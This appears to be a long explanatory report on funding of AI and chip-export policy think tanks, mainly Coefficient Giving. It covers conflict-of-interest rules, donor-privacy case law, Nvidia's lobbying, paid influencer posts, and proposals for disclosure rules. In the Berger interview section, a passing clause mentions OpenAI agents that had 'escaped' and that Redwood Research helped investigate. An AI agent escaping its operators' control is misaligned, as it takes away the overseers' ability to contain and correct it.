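Coefficient Giving has rules to stop its staff from favouring friends. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires employees who investigate grants to list the relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can bring in an independent reviewer or take the employee off the grant. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards. These rules make the choice of grantees fairer, but they do not affect whether a fairly chosen grantee gives the donor influence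 in Washington.

### Choosing the experts

The critics' main objection is that donors choose which experts Washington hears, and editorial independence does not answer it. Suppose ten equally good chip specialists are evenly split between supporting and opposing strict controls. If a donor pays the five supporters to work full time on the subject and the other five take jobs elsewhere, a congressional aide looking for expert advice will mostly find people who favour strict controls, even though nobody has changed a view or altered a sentence.

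Another argument is that donors back people who already agree with them. If so, the researchers haven't sold their opinions, but donors can still shape the debate by funding them, without asking anyone to change their mind.

Coefficient Giving openly considers policy results when it judges its grantees. In July 2026 it appointed Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy, responsible for its US AI policy work and its government relations. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, one of the think tanks whose staff criticised Nvidia that November. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Coefficient Giving praised the institute, an early grantee, for its "counterfactual policy impact", meaning policy changes that would not otherwise have happened.

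Coefficient Giving helps create organisations as well as choosing among existing ones. In 2026 it wrote, "When we think an organization should exist and doesn't ..." Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. This is not policy spending, but some of the people whose careers it supports will later advise governments. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it.

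Funders can also leave people out when they choose grantees. Good Ventures has declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though Open Philanthropy offered proposals for this work to its other donors.

Every funder chooses what to support, including universities, companies and the federal agencies that pay for most of RAND's work. Defenders of the grants can argue that the field needs more donors with different views. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre that studies philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz always intended Coefficient Giving's research to be available to other donors. But she described those donors as "operating from similar principles", so they would add money without necessarily adding disagreement. Chipmakers can afford to fund the opposing case on export controls, but the civil rights groups that Raji described as outmatched have no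 backer of comparable size.

### Expertise the government lacks

Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it grew because Washington had too few staff who understood the technology. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

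The defenders' best practical argument may be that if donors stopped paying for outside experts, congressional staff would probably rely more on companies with a direct financial interest in the policy. A Senate aide who has to assess a limit on chip performance within days will ask someone for help, and Nvidia's employees know the most about its chips.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, extended the argument in a September 2026 interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He said that governments have set up AI safety institutes but have had trouble keeping staff. Donors, he said, can train specialists before a government is ready to regulate, and regulators can hire them later. He said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." When Smith asked whether organisations such as Redwood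 Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, would exist without philanthropy, Berger said they clearly would not.

He also told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack the backing of most voters or a market. That is a reasonable view of charity, and it explains the couple's spending on farm animals as well as AI. It is also why critics want more disclosure. If most voters would not choose a cause, they have a particular interest in knowing who is paying to promote it to their representatives.

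Berger spoke before the White House took up the subject later that month. He conceded that the effective altruism label carries "a lot of baggage" and said many of his staff came from outside the movement. In mid-September, Protos reported brief replies from him and Moskovitz to Kevin Bass's charge about the Anthropic shares. These appear to be the donors' most recent public replies, and they dealt with who might profit and did not discuss policy grants. Neither man seems to have publicly answered the memo circulated in the White House or the November complaints about Tarbell and Nvidia.

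The movement's representatives have been more willing to talk. Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because "people are curious to learn about us now", according to Khaleej Times. His organisation supports the movement but does not direct it, and he was not speaking for Coefficient Giving.

### If research counted as lobbying

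If policy research counted as lobbying, the present tax code would stop private foundations from funding it. Suppose Congress changed the definition of lobbying to include any study meant to influence policy, and Good Ventures then made another grant like the $38.92 million it listed for CSET in August 2021. The foundation would owe a 20 per cent tax, or about $7.8 million, and a further $38.92 million if it did not correct the mistake in time.

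If such studies counted as lobbying, the recipients would also face penalties. Under the 501(h) test, even the largest charity may spend only $1 million a year on lobbying. If RAND used that test and spent a $10.5 million gift on such studies in one year, it would exceed the limit by $9.5 million and owe about $2.4 million in tax. If it kept overspending by that much, it could lose its tax exemption.

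The change would also affect a patients' charity that studies drug prices, an environmental group that measures river pollution, and a conservative think tank that argues against chip controls. Each would have to give up the work or move it to a 501(c)(4) organisation. Those organisations need not name their donors, so a reform meant to expose donors could hide more of them.

The Supreme Court has also read "lobbying" narrowly. In the early 1950s a House committee investigating lobbying demanded that Edward Rumely, whose organisation sold conservative political books, name the people who bought them in bulk to give away. Rumely refused, and a jury convicted him of contempt of Congress. The Supreme Court sided with him in *United States v. Rumely* (1953). It held that the committee's authority over "lobbying activities" covered direct approaches to Congress, not attempts to influence public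 opinion through books. The justices chose this reading to avoid deciding whether a broader one would violate the First Amendment.

These objections are strong against changing the tax definition of lobbying, but much weaker against requiring a witness to name the foundation that paid for a study. That requirement would trigger no tax and take the witness a few minutes to follow.

### The right to keep donors private

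The legal case for donor privacy comes from the civil rights era. In 1956 Alabama sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), arguing that it had failed to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered the association to hand over the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP produced other records but refused to name its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000.

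In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list. The NAACP had shown that some members whose names became public had lost their jobs or faced other economic reprisals and physical threats. The justices held that compelled disclosure can restrict freedom of association even if the state bans nothing, because people who expect such treatment will leave a group or never join it. Alabama also had no good reason to demand the list, since the names had little bearing on whether the NAACP should have registered with the state.

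Later decisions developed this reasoning into a test called exacting scrutiny, which requires that the disclosure be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) the Court added that the demand must be narrowly tailored. The government does not have to use the least restrictive method, but it must show that it seriously considered less intrusive ones.

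The case concerned Schedule B, the list of large contributors that charities send to the IRS. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general an unredacted copy, which usually named everyone who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The state promised to keep the lists confidential. Two conservative charities, one with ties to the businessman Charles Koch, sued and presented evidence that their supporters had received threats. They also found that California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the schedules on its website.

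California lost 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted the state's important interest in catching fraud by charities, but found a "dramatic mismatch" between that interest and the method. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, and nearly all had to submit the schedule. The state rarely used these lists to start investigations, and it could have subpoenaed a particular charity's list when it had grounds for suspicion. Roberts concluded that California mainly wanted the lists for convenience.

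The majority struck down the requirement for every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that many donors are happy to be known, and argued that the Court should have protected only charities that could show a real risk of reprisals.

*Bonta* does not forbid lobbying disclosure. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Court upheld an earlier lobbying law because members of Congress need to know who is paying the people who lobby them, and *Bonta* left that decision in place. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule that a lobbying registrant must name organisations that both fund and help to plan its lobbying. The National Association of Manufacturers had challenged the rule because it feared boycotts and harassment of its members. The court assumed that the rule had to pass strict scrutiny, a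 harder test than the one in *Bonta*, and found that it did.

Courts would therefore be fairly likely to uphold a law that made think tanks name the donors behind a meeting with a senator. Requiring every charity that publishes policy research to list all its donors would be much more like California's law. A rule for studies that are later used in such meetings would fall between the two, and neither line of cases settles whether it would be constitutional.

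The privacy cases also do little to keep Good Ventures' own grants private. Private foundations already publish their donors and grants as a condition of their tax status, and Roberts noted that rules tied to tax exemption might raise different issues from California's. The cases matter more for people who give to ordinary charities or through donor-advised funds.

### Fear of retaliation

Events in 2026 gave donors more reason to worry about government lists. In a letter of 2 September, senators described the Treasury's reported review of left-leaning groups (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). People close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were reportedly preparing a "blueprint" for revoking the groups' tax exemptions, and officials wanted to finish much of the work before the November elections.

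The senators connected this plan to a September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, which they said treated opinions such as "anti-capitalism" as signs of danger. That December, Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, ordered law enforcement to map the financial sponsors of what she called "Antifa-aligned extremists", a task for which donor lists would be very useful. According to the letter, IRS criminal investigators were working with the FBI to examine nonprofits.

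The letter is evidence of a plan that a newspaper reported, but it does not show that the IRS had punished anyone. IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano had testified earlier in the year that the agency had "never" acted on the president's remarks about his critics. The senators gave the Treasury until 15 September to produce the blueprint and name the officials behind it. They also reminded Bessent that Republicans had made the same complaint in 2013, when conservative groups accused the IRS of singling out their applications for tax exemption.

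Coefficient Giving's donors had their own reasons for concern within weeks. Yáñez-Richards reported that a memo circulated in the White House later that month called effective altruism globalist and sectarian. Secrecy about past grants can no longer protect Moskovitz and Tuna, whose names critics already know, but it could still protect a less famous donor, or a small grantee that works with Republican offices and would rather not appear on a list of effective altruist organisations.

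Fear of retaliation also makes the donors' voluntary disclosure less dependable. Critics have taken many of their figures from databases the donors chose to publish, so each attack gives the donors a reason to publish less. Coefficient Giving can already do so under its exception for politically sensitive grants.

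## The case for one disclosure rule for all funders

Transparency reformers object that American law requires some payments to think tanks to be disclosed and lets others stay private, depending on who makes them. They take no side on chip controls or effective altruism. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $240,597 for the Institute for Security and Technology's work on enforcing the chip rules. The public record would have looked quite different if the same sum had come from another kind of funder.

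| Giver | What the law makes public |
|---|---|
| Private foundation | Recipient, amount and purpose, on the foundation's tax return |
| Donor-advised fund | The same, under the name of the charity that holds the account |
| Federal agency | Recipient and amount, in the government's online spending records |
| Foreign government | Only what a House witness or a registered foreign agent must report |
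| Company | Nothing, unless it gives through its own foundation |
| Individual | Nothing |

Foundations such as Good Ventures are the easiest private funders to trace, while chip companies are among the hardest. A law that covered only Moskovitz and Tuna's money would therefore add detail where the record is already most complete. Reformers would rather have every funder report the same facts: who paid, how much and for what.

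The fullest version of this argument is *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that wants a less military foreign policy. It cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who thinks funding think tanks "can be as valuable as spending on lobbyists" because the law regulates it less. It also cites a 2022 survey in which only 48 per cent of Americans thought policy experts were valuable to society, compared with 82 per cent for doctors. The most common reason for doubt was a suspected hidden agenda, followed by not knowing who paid the expert.

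### What chip companies report

Nvidia increased its federal lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents about 20 large chip and technology companies, spent a record $1.8 million in 2025. CBS took these figures from the companies' own filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. It also reported a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million, which must include other years or other spending, because the 2025 figures total only about $6.8 million.

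Lobbying filings give a fair idea of what a company lobbied on. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reports that Nvidia listed semiconductor trade policy, AI export controls and the Export Control Reform Act for the first quarter of 2025. A year earlier, its outside lobbyists had listed subjects such as chip subsidies and wireless communications.

Lobbying reports show much less about how the lobbying worked. Two anonymous sources told CBS News that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler several times a day. Teter also sits on the association's board, and a former association official, also anonymous, said that Nvidia used the association to press for its own aims and even vetoed statements that acknowledged national security concerns. Nvidia's spokesperson described Teter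 as "forthright" and respectful. A lobbying report would show only that Nvidia had approached the Commerce Department, and would name Teter as a lobbyist only if he spent at least a fifth of his time lobbying.

Outsiders who want the rest must request it from the government. In autumn 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight sent six agencies records requests for emails, calendar entries and messages between Nvidia's executives and senior officials, Common Dreams reported. Agencies can take months or years to answer such requests.

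Nvidia's gifts connected with the president fall under different disclosure rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Jensen Huang gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia pledged $25 million for the new White House ballroom. Inaugural committees must publish their larger donors. The ballroom money goes to a charity, the Trust for the National Mall, which can remove donors' names from its public tax return. NVIDIA (2025) confirmed its donation in a letter to Warren, after Huang had discussed it in interviews.

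Nobody can properly compare what chip companies and philanthropic donors spend on research and persuasion about chip exports, because many of the figures are private. Nvidia and its trade association together reported about $6.8 million in lobbying for 2025, but that total covers lobbying on every subject and leaves out whatever the companies gave to think tanks. CSET's general support grant of August 2021 alone averaged about $13 million a year, though it paid for a research centre that does much besides study chips.

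### Paid posts in favour of chip sales

On 16 November 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported that more than 80 right-wing influencers had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and others attacked "AI doomers".

Many of the posts on X contained shortened links that passed through mycreator.studio, a site that recorded the influencer and the campaign. The investigators traced the site to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers. They found more than 8,000 posts with such links, according to TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*. Most of these posts were for campaigns unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns were about AI.

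This kind of evidence is stronger for showing that the posts belonged to organised campaigns than for showing who paid for them. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* reports that one post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most carried no label. Build American AI is an advocacy group backed by the AI industry and an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at the group's launch that it would run advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. Other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action, a group connected to David Sacks.

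The Midas Project could not show that either group had financed all the campaigns, and it found no conclusive link to Nvidia. Nvidia, Urban Legend and the two groups did not answer TechRadar's questions. Cybernews reported that new links from the influencers began to pass through a different web address the day after the Midas Project sent Urban Legend its findings.

The accounts that supported chip exports had about 14 million followers in total, counting a person once for each account they followed. That total doesn't measure how many people read the posts.

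The same organisation had looked at chip policy in January, when about a dozen conservative accounts began attacking the AI Overwatch Act within two days. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published in the Midas Project's newsletter, Model Republic, found shared phrases and, in two posts, the same misprint, a small L in place of the capital I in "AI". Several posts blamed Democrats for a bill whose sponsors were all Republicans. Model Republic acknowledged that the people posting might have shared talking points without payment, and one of them, Laura Loomer, has denied taking money for posts. The link data in the November report are considerably stronger evidence than matching phrases.

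None of this spending had to appear in a lobbying report, because the LDA exempts messages to the public. No federal rule requires influencers to disclose payments for supporting a candidate, and only a few states have one, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Campaign finance laws are even less likely to cover a post about an export rule, which need not mention a candidate. A company that bought a television advertisement against the same bill would have to identify itself on screen, as Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* points out.

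The Midas Project has a stake in this argument too. In an appeal on Manifund, it said its money came mainly from individuals and that it expected a grant from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some groups on the safety side also keep their donors anonymous. Transformer criticised one of them, Public First Action, for doing so.

### Company grants to think tanks

Whether a chip company's gift to a think tank becomes public depends on the think tank. In *Our Supporters*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which studies technology and economic policy in Washington, lists 61 donors that gave more than $10,000 in its last financial year. They include Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association, as well as Anthropic, which is on the other side of the argument over exports. One donor is listed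 only as "Anonymous".

The list gives no amounts. Nvidia's contribution could be $11,000 or a large part of the foundation's budget, and more of Nvidia's money may reach the foundation through the trade association. Some of Coefficient Giving's grantees are much more exact. Epoch AI gives the month and dollar amount of each of the larger donations it receives, such as $600,000 for computing in July 2026.

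Older Washington institutions fall between the two. In *Our Donors*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large foreign policy think tank, names everyone who gave $5,000 or more and lists companies separately from foundations and governments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which has received money from both Open Philanthropy and defence contractors, promises to name all its donors every year and says it does not lobby.

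A disclosure rule that covered companies but left out rich individuals would miss some ties to companies. The Searchlight Institute, a new think tank, has urged Democrats to regulate AI more lightly. Its board, which it had not made public, included Simone Coxe, a large Democratic donor with a stake in Nvidia, according to Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026). Her stake and board seat don't show that Nvidia had any part in the institute's work.

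#### Ratings of openness

Quincy Institute researchers score think tanks from zero to five. A think tank gets one point for each of the following:

- publishing a list of donors;
- having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more on the list;
- updating the list every year.

It gets two more points for giving exact amounts, or one for sorting donors into at least four bands by size.

When the Quincy Institute scored 50 prominent think tanks on funding transparency, nine got four or five, 23 fell in the middle and 18 got zero. CSIS, CNAS and the Quincy Institute itself each got four. The institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the 75 foreign policy think tanks in a wider survey disclosed no donors.

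On the same questions, ITIF would score two because it has an anonymous donor and only one band. This assumes it renews its list each year. Epoch AI would score at least four.

Some groups on both sides of the debate over chip controls keep their donors secret. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, endorsed the AI Overwatch Act but publishes nothing about its donors, so readers can't tell whether any of them have an interest in the bill.

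The score measures whether a think tank publishes a list of its donors, not how much they influence its work, so a think tank that depends entirely on one named company could score five. The Quincy Institute also counts only money from governments and military contractors, saying it lacked the resources to cover foundations, individuals and other industries. Its totals leave out grants from Good Ventures and Nvidia.

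### Truth in Testimony

The House of Representatives already requires some disclosure from experts who appear before its committees. Under its "Truth in Testimony" rule, witnesses from outside government submit a curriculum vitae and a form. The form lists federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent received in the previous 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing. Witnesses give the amount and source of each federal award, and the amount and country of each foreign payment.

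Witnesses must also say whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The House added this requirement in January 2021, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021). The committee must publish the form 24 hours before the witness appears if practicable, and otherwise within a day afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

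The rule doesn't require witnesses to disclose private donors. Someone from the Institute for Security and Technology who testified about smuggled chips would not have to mention Open Philanthropy, and an ITIF witness could leave out Nvidia. An Nvidia director would have to report the directorship, so the rule covers companies that testify on their own behalf but not those that pay for somebody else's research.

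Even the existing questions are easy to avoid. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* lets witnesses say that they represent only themselves, which exempts them from disclosing their employer's grants. Many witnesses ignore the form, according to the Quincy Institute, and the Senate doesn't have one. Between 2021 and 2024, about a third of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, came from organisations that disclose no donors.

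#### Attempts to widen the rule

In November 2021 Jim Banks, then a House member and later the senator behind the GAIN AI Act, proposed requiring every think tank witness to list the think tank's foreign government donors, even when testifying in a personal capacity. Axios' *First look* (2021) reported that he wanted Democratic co-sponsors. A witness who knowingly hid a payment would have lost the right to testify. His resolution would also have narrowed the question about directorships to organizations that had received certain foreign payments, so an adviser to an American chip company might no longer have had to mention that role. The resolution never reached a vote in the House (LegiList, 2021).

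The Quincy Institute wants a broader change: a disclosure form in both chambers, with penalties for misleading answers, no exception for witnesses who speak only for themselves, and questions about relevant private interests. Depending on its wording, both Open Philanthropy and Nvidia could appear on such a form, but only when a grantee testified. Most of the briefings and workshops the institute's grant paid for would still go undisclosed.

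This would be the easiest reform to adopt. The House votes on its rules at the start of each Congress, next in January 2027, and does not need the Senate or the president to change them. Naming donors will certainly lead members at some hearings to attack the witness and ignore the evidence, which is the usual objection. But witnesses whose donors are public already face such attacks, while those from secretive organisations avoid them, so the current system rewards secrecy.

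### Bills in Congress

#### Who paid for studies sent to agencies

The most detailed proposal is the EXPERTS Act, which Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, introduced in November 2025. The two argue that companies have more power over federal rules than the public does, partly because companies "fund sham scientific studies" and submit them with their comments (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Warren Introduce Legislation to Curb Corporate Influence on Federal Regulation*, 2025).

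Anyone who included a study in a comment to an agency would have to disclose the amount and source of its funding and whether anyone had privately reviewed or edited it. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supports the bill, says similar requirements would apply to other submitted studies that had not been peer reviewed. The agency would also have to flag a conflict of interest if a body it regulates had supplied 10 per cent or more of the funding, or had conducted, reviewed or revised the study. The agency could ignore studies submitted without the disclosures.

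If the Institute for Security and Technology sent BIS a study funded by its $240,597 grant, it would have to report the amount and source of the money. But if the grant had come through a donor-advised fund, the institute might truthfully name only the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, unless the agency's rules also required it to disclose who had recommended the grant.

A study that Nvidia financed would need the same disclosure and would also carry the conflict flag, because BIS regulates Nvidia. Good Ventures is not regulated by BIS, so its study would have no flag. The bill therefore requires both funders to disclose names and amounts but treats a commercial interest as more suspect than a philanthropic one. It is less clear how the bill would treat Nvidia's general gifts to ITIF, which pay for no particular study.

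A more basic difficulty is that a law meant to expose who pays for regulatory research might not apply to chip rules at all unless Congress said otherwise. The House version amends title 5 of the US Code, which contains the ordinary procedures for making federal rules (GovInfo, *Experts Protect Effective Rules, Transparency, and Stability Act of 2025*, 2025). The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of those procedures.

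Opponents can object that a funder's name doesn't show whether a study is right, and that an agency could use a missing disclosure form as an excuse to discard inconvenient evidence. Much of the bill also has nothing to do with donors. It would fine companies that give agencies false information, and it would restore the doctrine that courts should defer to agencies' reasonable readings of the law, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A Republican who liked the disclosure rule would have to accept these provisions too.

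No Republican has signed on to either bill. The House bill went to the Judiciary and Oversight committees, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows the Senate version in the Homeland Security committee with no further action. Both lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

#### Donor lists for think tanks

Two earlier bills with sponsors from both parties, the Think Tank Transparency Act and the Fighting Foreign Influence Act, would have required think tanks to disclose money from foreign governments. Neither had become law when the Quincy Institute published its brief. The bills would not have required disclosure of the Institute for Security and Technology grant or of a gift from an American company.

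The executive branch has tried a milder version. In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked think tanks that wanted to deal with his department to disclose their foreign government funding on their websites. The Biden administration dropped the request in 2023 without explanation.

The Quincy Institute would go further and require every nonprofit that seeks to influence policy to name its corporate and government donors above $10,000, with civil penalties for those that refuse. ITIF would then be legally required to disclose Nvidia's support, which it now does voluntarily. But the proposal doesn't mention private foundations or individuals, so it would not require the Institute for Security and Technology to name Open Philanthropy. It also would not cover personal donations from Moskovitz, Tallinn or Coxe.

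A single rule for all funders would have to close that gap, and that part of the rule would come closest to covering the kind of donor lists the Supreme Court has protected. Think tanks worry mainly about exposure. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, accepted that fear of political retribution was one reason they were reluctant to disclose donors, but added that many had kept their donors private long before the latest threats, often because they depended on special interests. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* argues that scrutiny is the purpose of transparency. That argument is convincing for Nvidia or Northrop Grumman, which can defend themselves, but much less so for a private citizen who gives $12,000 to a group the administration dislikes. A disclosure threshold, set at $100,000 or at a share of the recipient's budget, would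 identify most of the influential donors while keeping most of the vulnerable ones private.

#### A wider definition of lobbyist

Other reformers would change the Lobbying Disclosure Act, objecting chiefly to its 20 per cent time test for lobbyists. In 2011 an American Bar Association task force recommended dropping the test and making registrants disclose more of the polling, public relations and coalition work that supports lobbying. Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act of 2018 would have treated nearly anyone paid to influence the government as a lobbyist. She and Jayapal introduced it again in 2020, and neither chamber voted on it.

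Without the 20 per cent test, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology who argued for stricter enforcement in two meetings with Senate staff would count as a lobbyist. The institute would have to register if its lobbying costs passed the quarterly threshold, and its lobbying reports would then show that it had lobbied the Senate on export controls.

Removing the threshold alone would reveal more about lobbyists than about their funders. A registrant has to identify an outside funder only if the funder takes an active part in the lobbying, so a report still would not name Open Philanthropy, and a report by ITIF would not name Nvidia. Congress would have to change that rule too. It would also have to decide whether charities could keep using the tax definition of lobbying, which leaves out lobbying on agency rules, and whether to cover contacts with the career officials who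 draft those rules.

Congress could address company grants more directly by requiring organisations registered under the LDA to list gifts to policy research groups in the reports they already file twice a year on their political contributions. Nvidia would then have to disclose what it gave ITIF. The change would not affect Good Ventures, which is not a registrant but already lists its grants on its tax return. Individual donors would still not have to disclose their gifts.

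The main objection to a wider definition of lobbying is that it would discourage useful contact. A chip engineer who visits the Senate twice a year may not want to be called a lobbyist, and the label can damage a career. The Obama administration kept recent lobbyists out of many government jobs, which staff at think tanks such as CNAS often hope to get. Some would avoid Congress to stay off the register, and more of the conversation would be left to companies whose lobbyists are already registered. Separating disclosure from lobbyist registration would help, because an organisation could then report its meetings and funders without having to call its researchers lobbyists.

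### The registers in Brussels and London

The European Union is closer than the United States to having a common rule. Its Transparency Register covers companies, trade associations, charities, think tanks and universities that try to influence EU policy or law. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, the activities covered include meetings, public campaigns and research carried out with the specific intention of influencing policy. Registration is formally voluntary, but commissioners and many senior officials will meet only registered organisations.

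An organisation that doesn't represent commercial interests must publish its budget and main sources of income. It must also name each contributor that gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of its budget, and state the amount. The rule treats money from foundations and companies the same way.

Under a rule that covers only donors who give more than a tenth of a think tank's yearly budget, the $240,597 grant would by itself have put its donor on the register only if the Institute for Security and Technology had a budget below about $2.4 million. A research centre that depended on one donor, as CSET has, would have to name that donor. Nvidia might well go unnamed at ITIF, which has 61 supporters above $10,000. At most nine of them can each provide over a tenth of the budget, and Nvidia need not be one of them. Twenty chip and technology companies could each give 4 per cent of a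 think tank's budget, 80 per cent in total, without being named.

A neutral rule can still affect the two sides unequally. A rule based on each funder's share of a group's funding exposes a concentrated donor but misses an industry that spreads its support, so critics of the Moskovitz and Tuna grants ought to favor it. Critics of Nvidia ought to favor a fixed threshold, such as $10,000, which covers both kinds of funder but requires naming many more people.

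Enforcement is the main weakness in Brussels. Registrants supply their own figures, and a small secretariat checks some of those figures. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the register gave useful but limited information, partly because some organisations could avoid disclosing their funding through how they described the interests they represented.

Britain's statutory lobbying register, which Parliament created in 2014, shows how much a narrow rule can leave out. It covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. A company's own lobbyists don't have to register, and neither do think tank researchers who speak for their own institution. If the Institute for Security and Technology worked in London, the register would not include its grant or its meetings. It would also omit Nvidia's gifts to ITIF and calls from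 Nvidia's general counsel to a minister.

Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. These would include a think tank's name and a few words on the subject of the meeting, but not the think tank's funders. The narrow register is simple and spares charities the paperwork. But a reader would learn more about Nvidia's lobbying from the American system, despite its gaps, because the LDA covers companies that employ their own lobbyists.

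## Whether funding changes what think tanks recommend

Disclosure rules can show who paid for a study, but not whether its author would have written something different without the money. Critics of the Moskovitz and Tuna grants think the money matters even when the researchers are sincere. The think tanks reply that no funder decides their conclusions. Both could be right, because grants can affect which views policymakers hear even if they don't change any researcher's mind.

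People also tend to confuse whether a donor influences a think tank with whether the think tank influences the government. Proof that officials copied a RAND proposal would show that RAND has influence, but not that anyone has influence over RAND.

### Influence, selection and amplification

When a donor who favours strict chip controls pays the salary of a researcher who recommends them, the money may have influenced the recommendation, meaning that the researcher would have recommended something else without it. This can happen even if the donor asked for nothing, for example if the researcher dropped an awkward finding for fear of losing the next grant.

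Selection means that the donor chose the researcher because the researcher already favoured strict controls, or held broader views that lead to supporting them. The researcher would have made the same recommendation without the grant.

Amplification means that funding gives one side more researchers, reports and meetings than it would otherwise have. Selection often leads to amplification, but not always. If a donor supports a professor who would have held the same post and written the same papers anyway, the donor has selected someone without amplifying anything.

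| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | A researcher changes position after a grant arrives or ends, while similar researchers without the grant do not | Positions stay the same when a funder arrives or leaves |
| Selection | Grantees published the donor's view before the first grant, and the donor turned down equally able people who disagreed | Grantees had no settled view, or the opposite one, when the donor chose them |
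| Amplification | Staff, reports and meetings on one side grow after a grant, while the views stay the same | Grantees would have done the same work with other money |

The table omits agreement between donor and grantee because such agreement is consistent with every row. If a donor funds only people who already agree with it, they will still agree after the grant, whether or not the money influences them.

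A good test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and follow what both groups wrote over the next few years. Coefficient Giving could supply the list of applicants, since it presumably has a ranked list of near misses from its 2026 call for proposals on AI governance. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI policy grants, so the best numbers come from other fields.

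### Corporate charity as political spending

The most careful statistical work is about companies. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) examined gifts made between 1998 and 2014 by 324 foundations attached to large American companies. They asked whether a foundation gave more to charities in a House member's district when that member became more useful to the company.

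The economists measured a member's usefulness to a company by counting how many subjects in the company's lobbying reports fell under committees on which the member sat. This count changes as members switch committees and companies' concerns shift. The economists then compared a foundation's gifts to the same district in different years, which removes the effect of permanent reasons for giving, such as a factory in the area.

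Gifts rose with the overlap. When a legislator left Congress, gifts fell and later recovered, as one would expect if a newcomer without seniority was less useful to the company. Campaign donations from the companies' political action committees followed the same pattern. In a separate test, a nonprofit with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to get a corporate foundation grant as a similar nonprofit in the same state without one.

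Bertrand and colleagues also estimated what share of corporate charity is political, assuming that all campaign donations are. A 1 per cent increase in the overlap was associated with increases of 0.637 per cent in campaign donations and 0.040 per cent in charitable gifts. Dividing 0.040 by 0.637 gives a political share of 6.3 per cent. Companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political part would be $1.13 billion, or roughly 35 per cent of total spending on federal lobbying that year.

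The estimate is based on the assumption that a committee seat raises the value of campaign donations and charitable gifts equally. If the seat raises the value of campaign donations twice as much as that of charitable gifts, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6 per cent.

For think tanks, this work establishes little beyond a political motive for corporate giving, because it tracks where companies sent their money without examining what the recipients then wrote or said. On the central estimate, more than 90% of corporate giving had no political purpose that the method could detect.

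### Grants followed by matching comments

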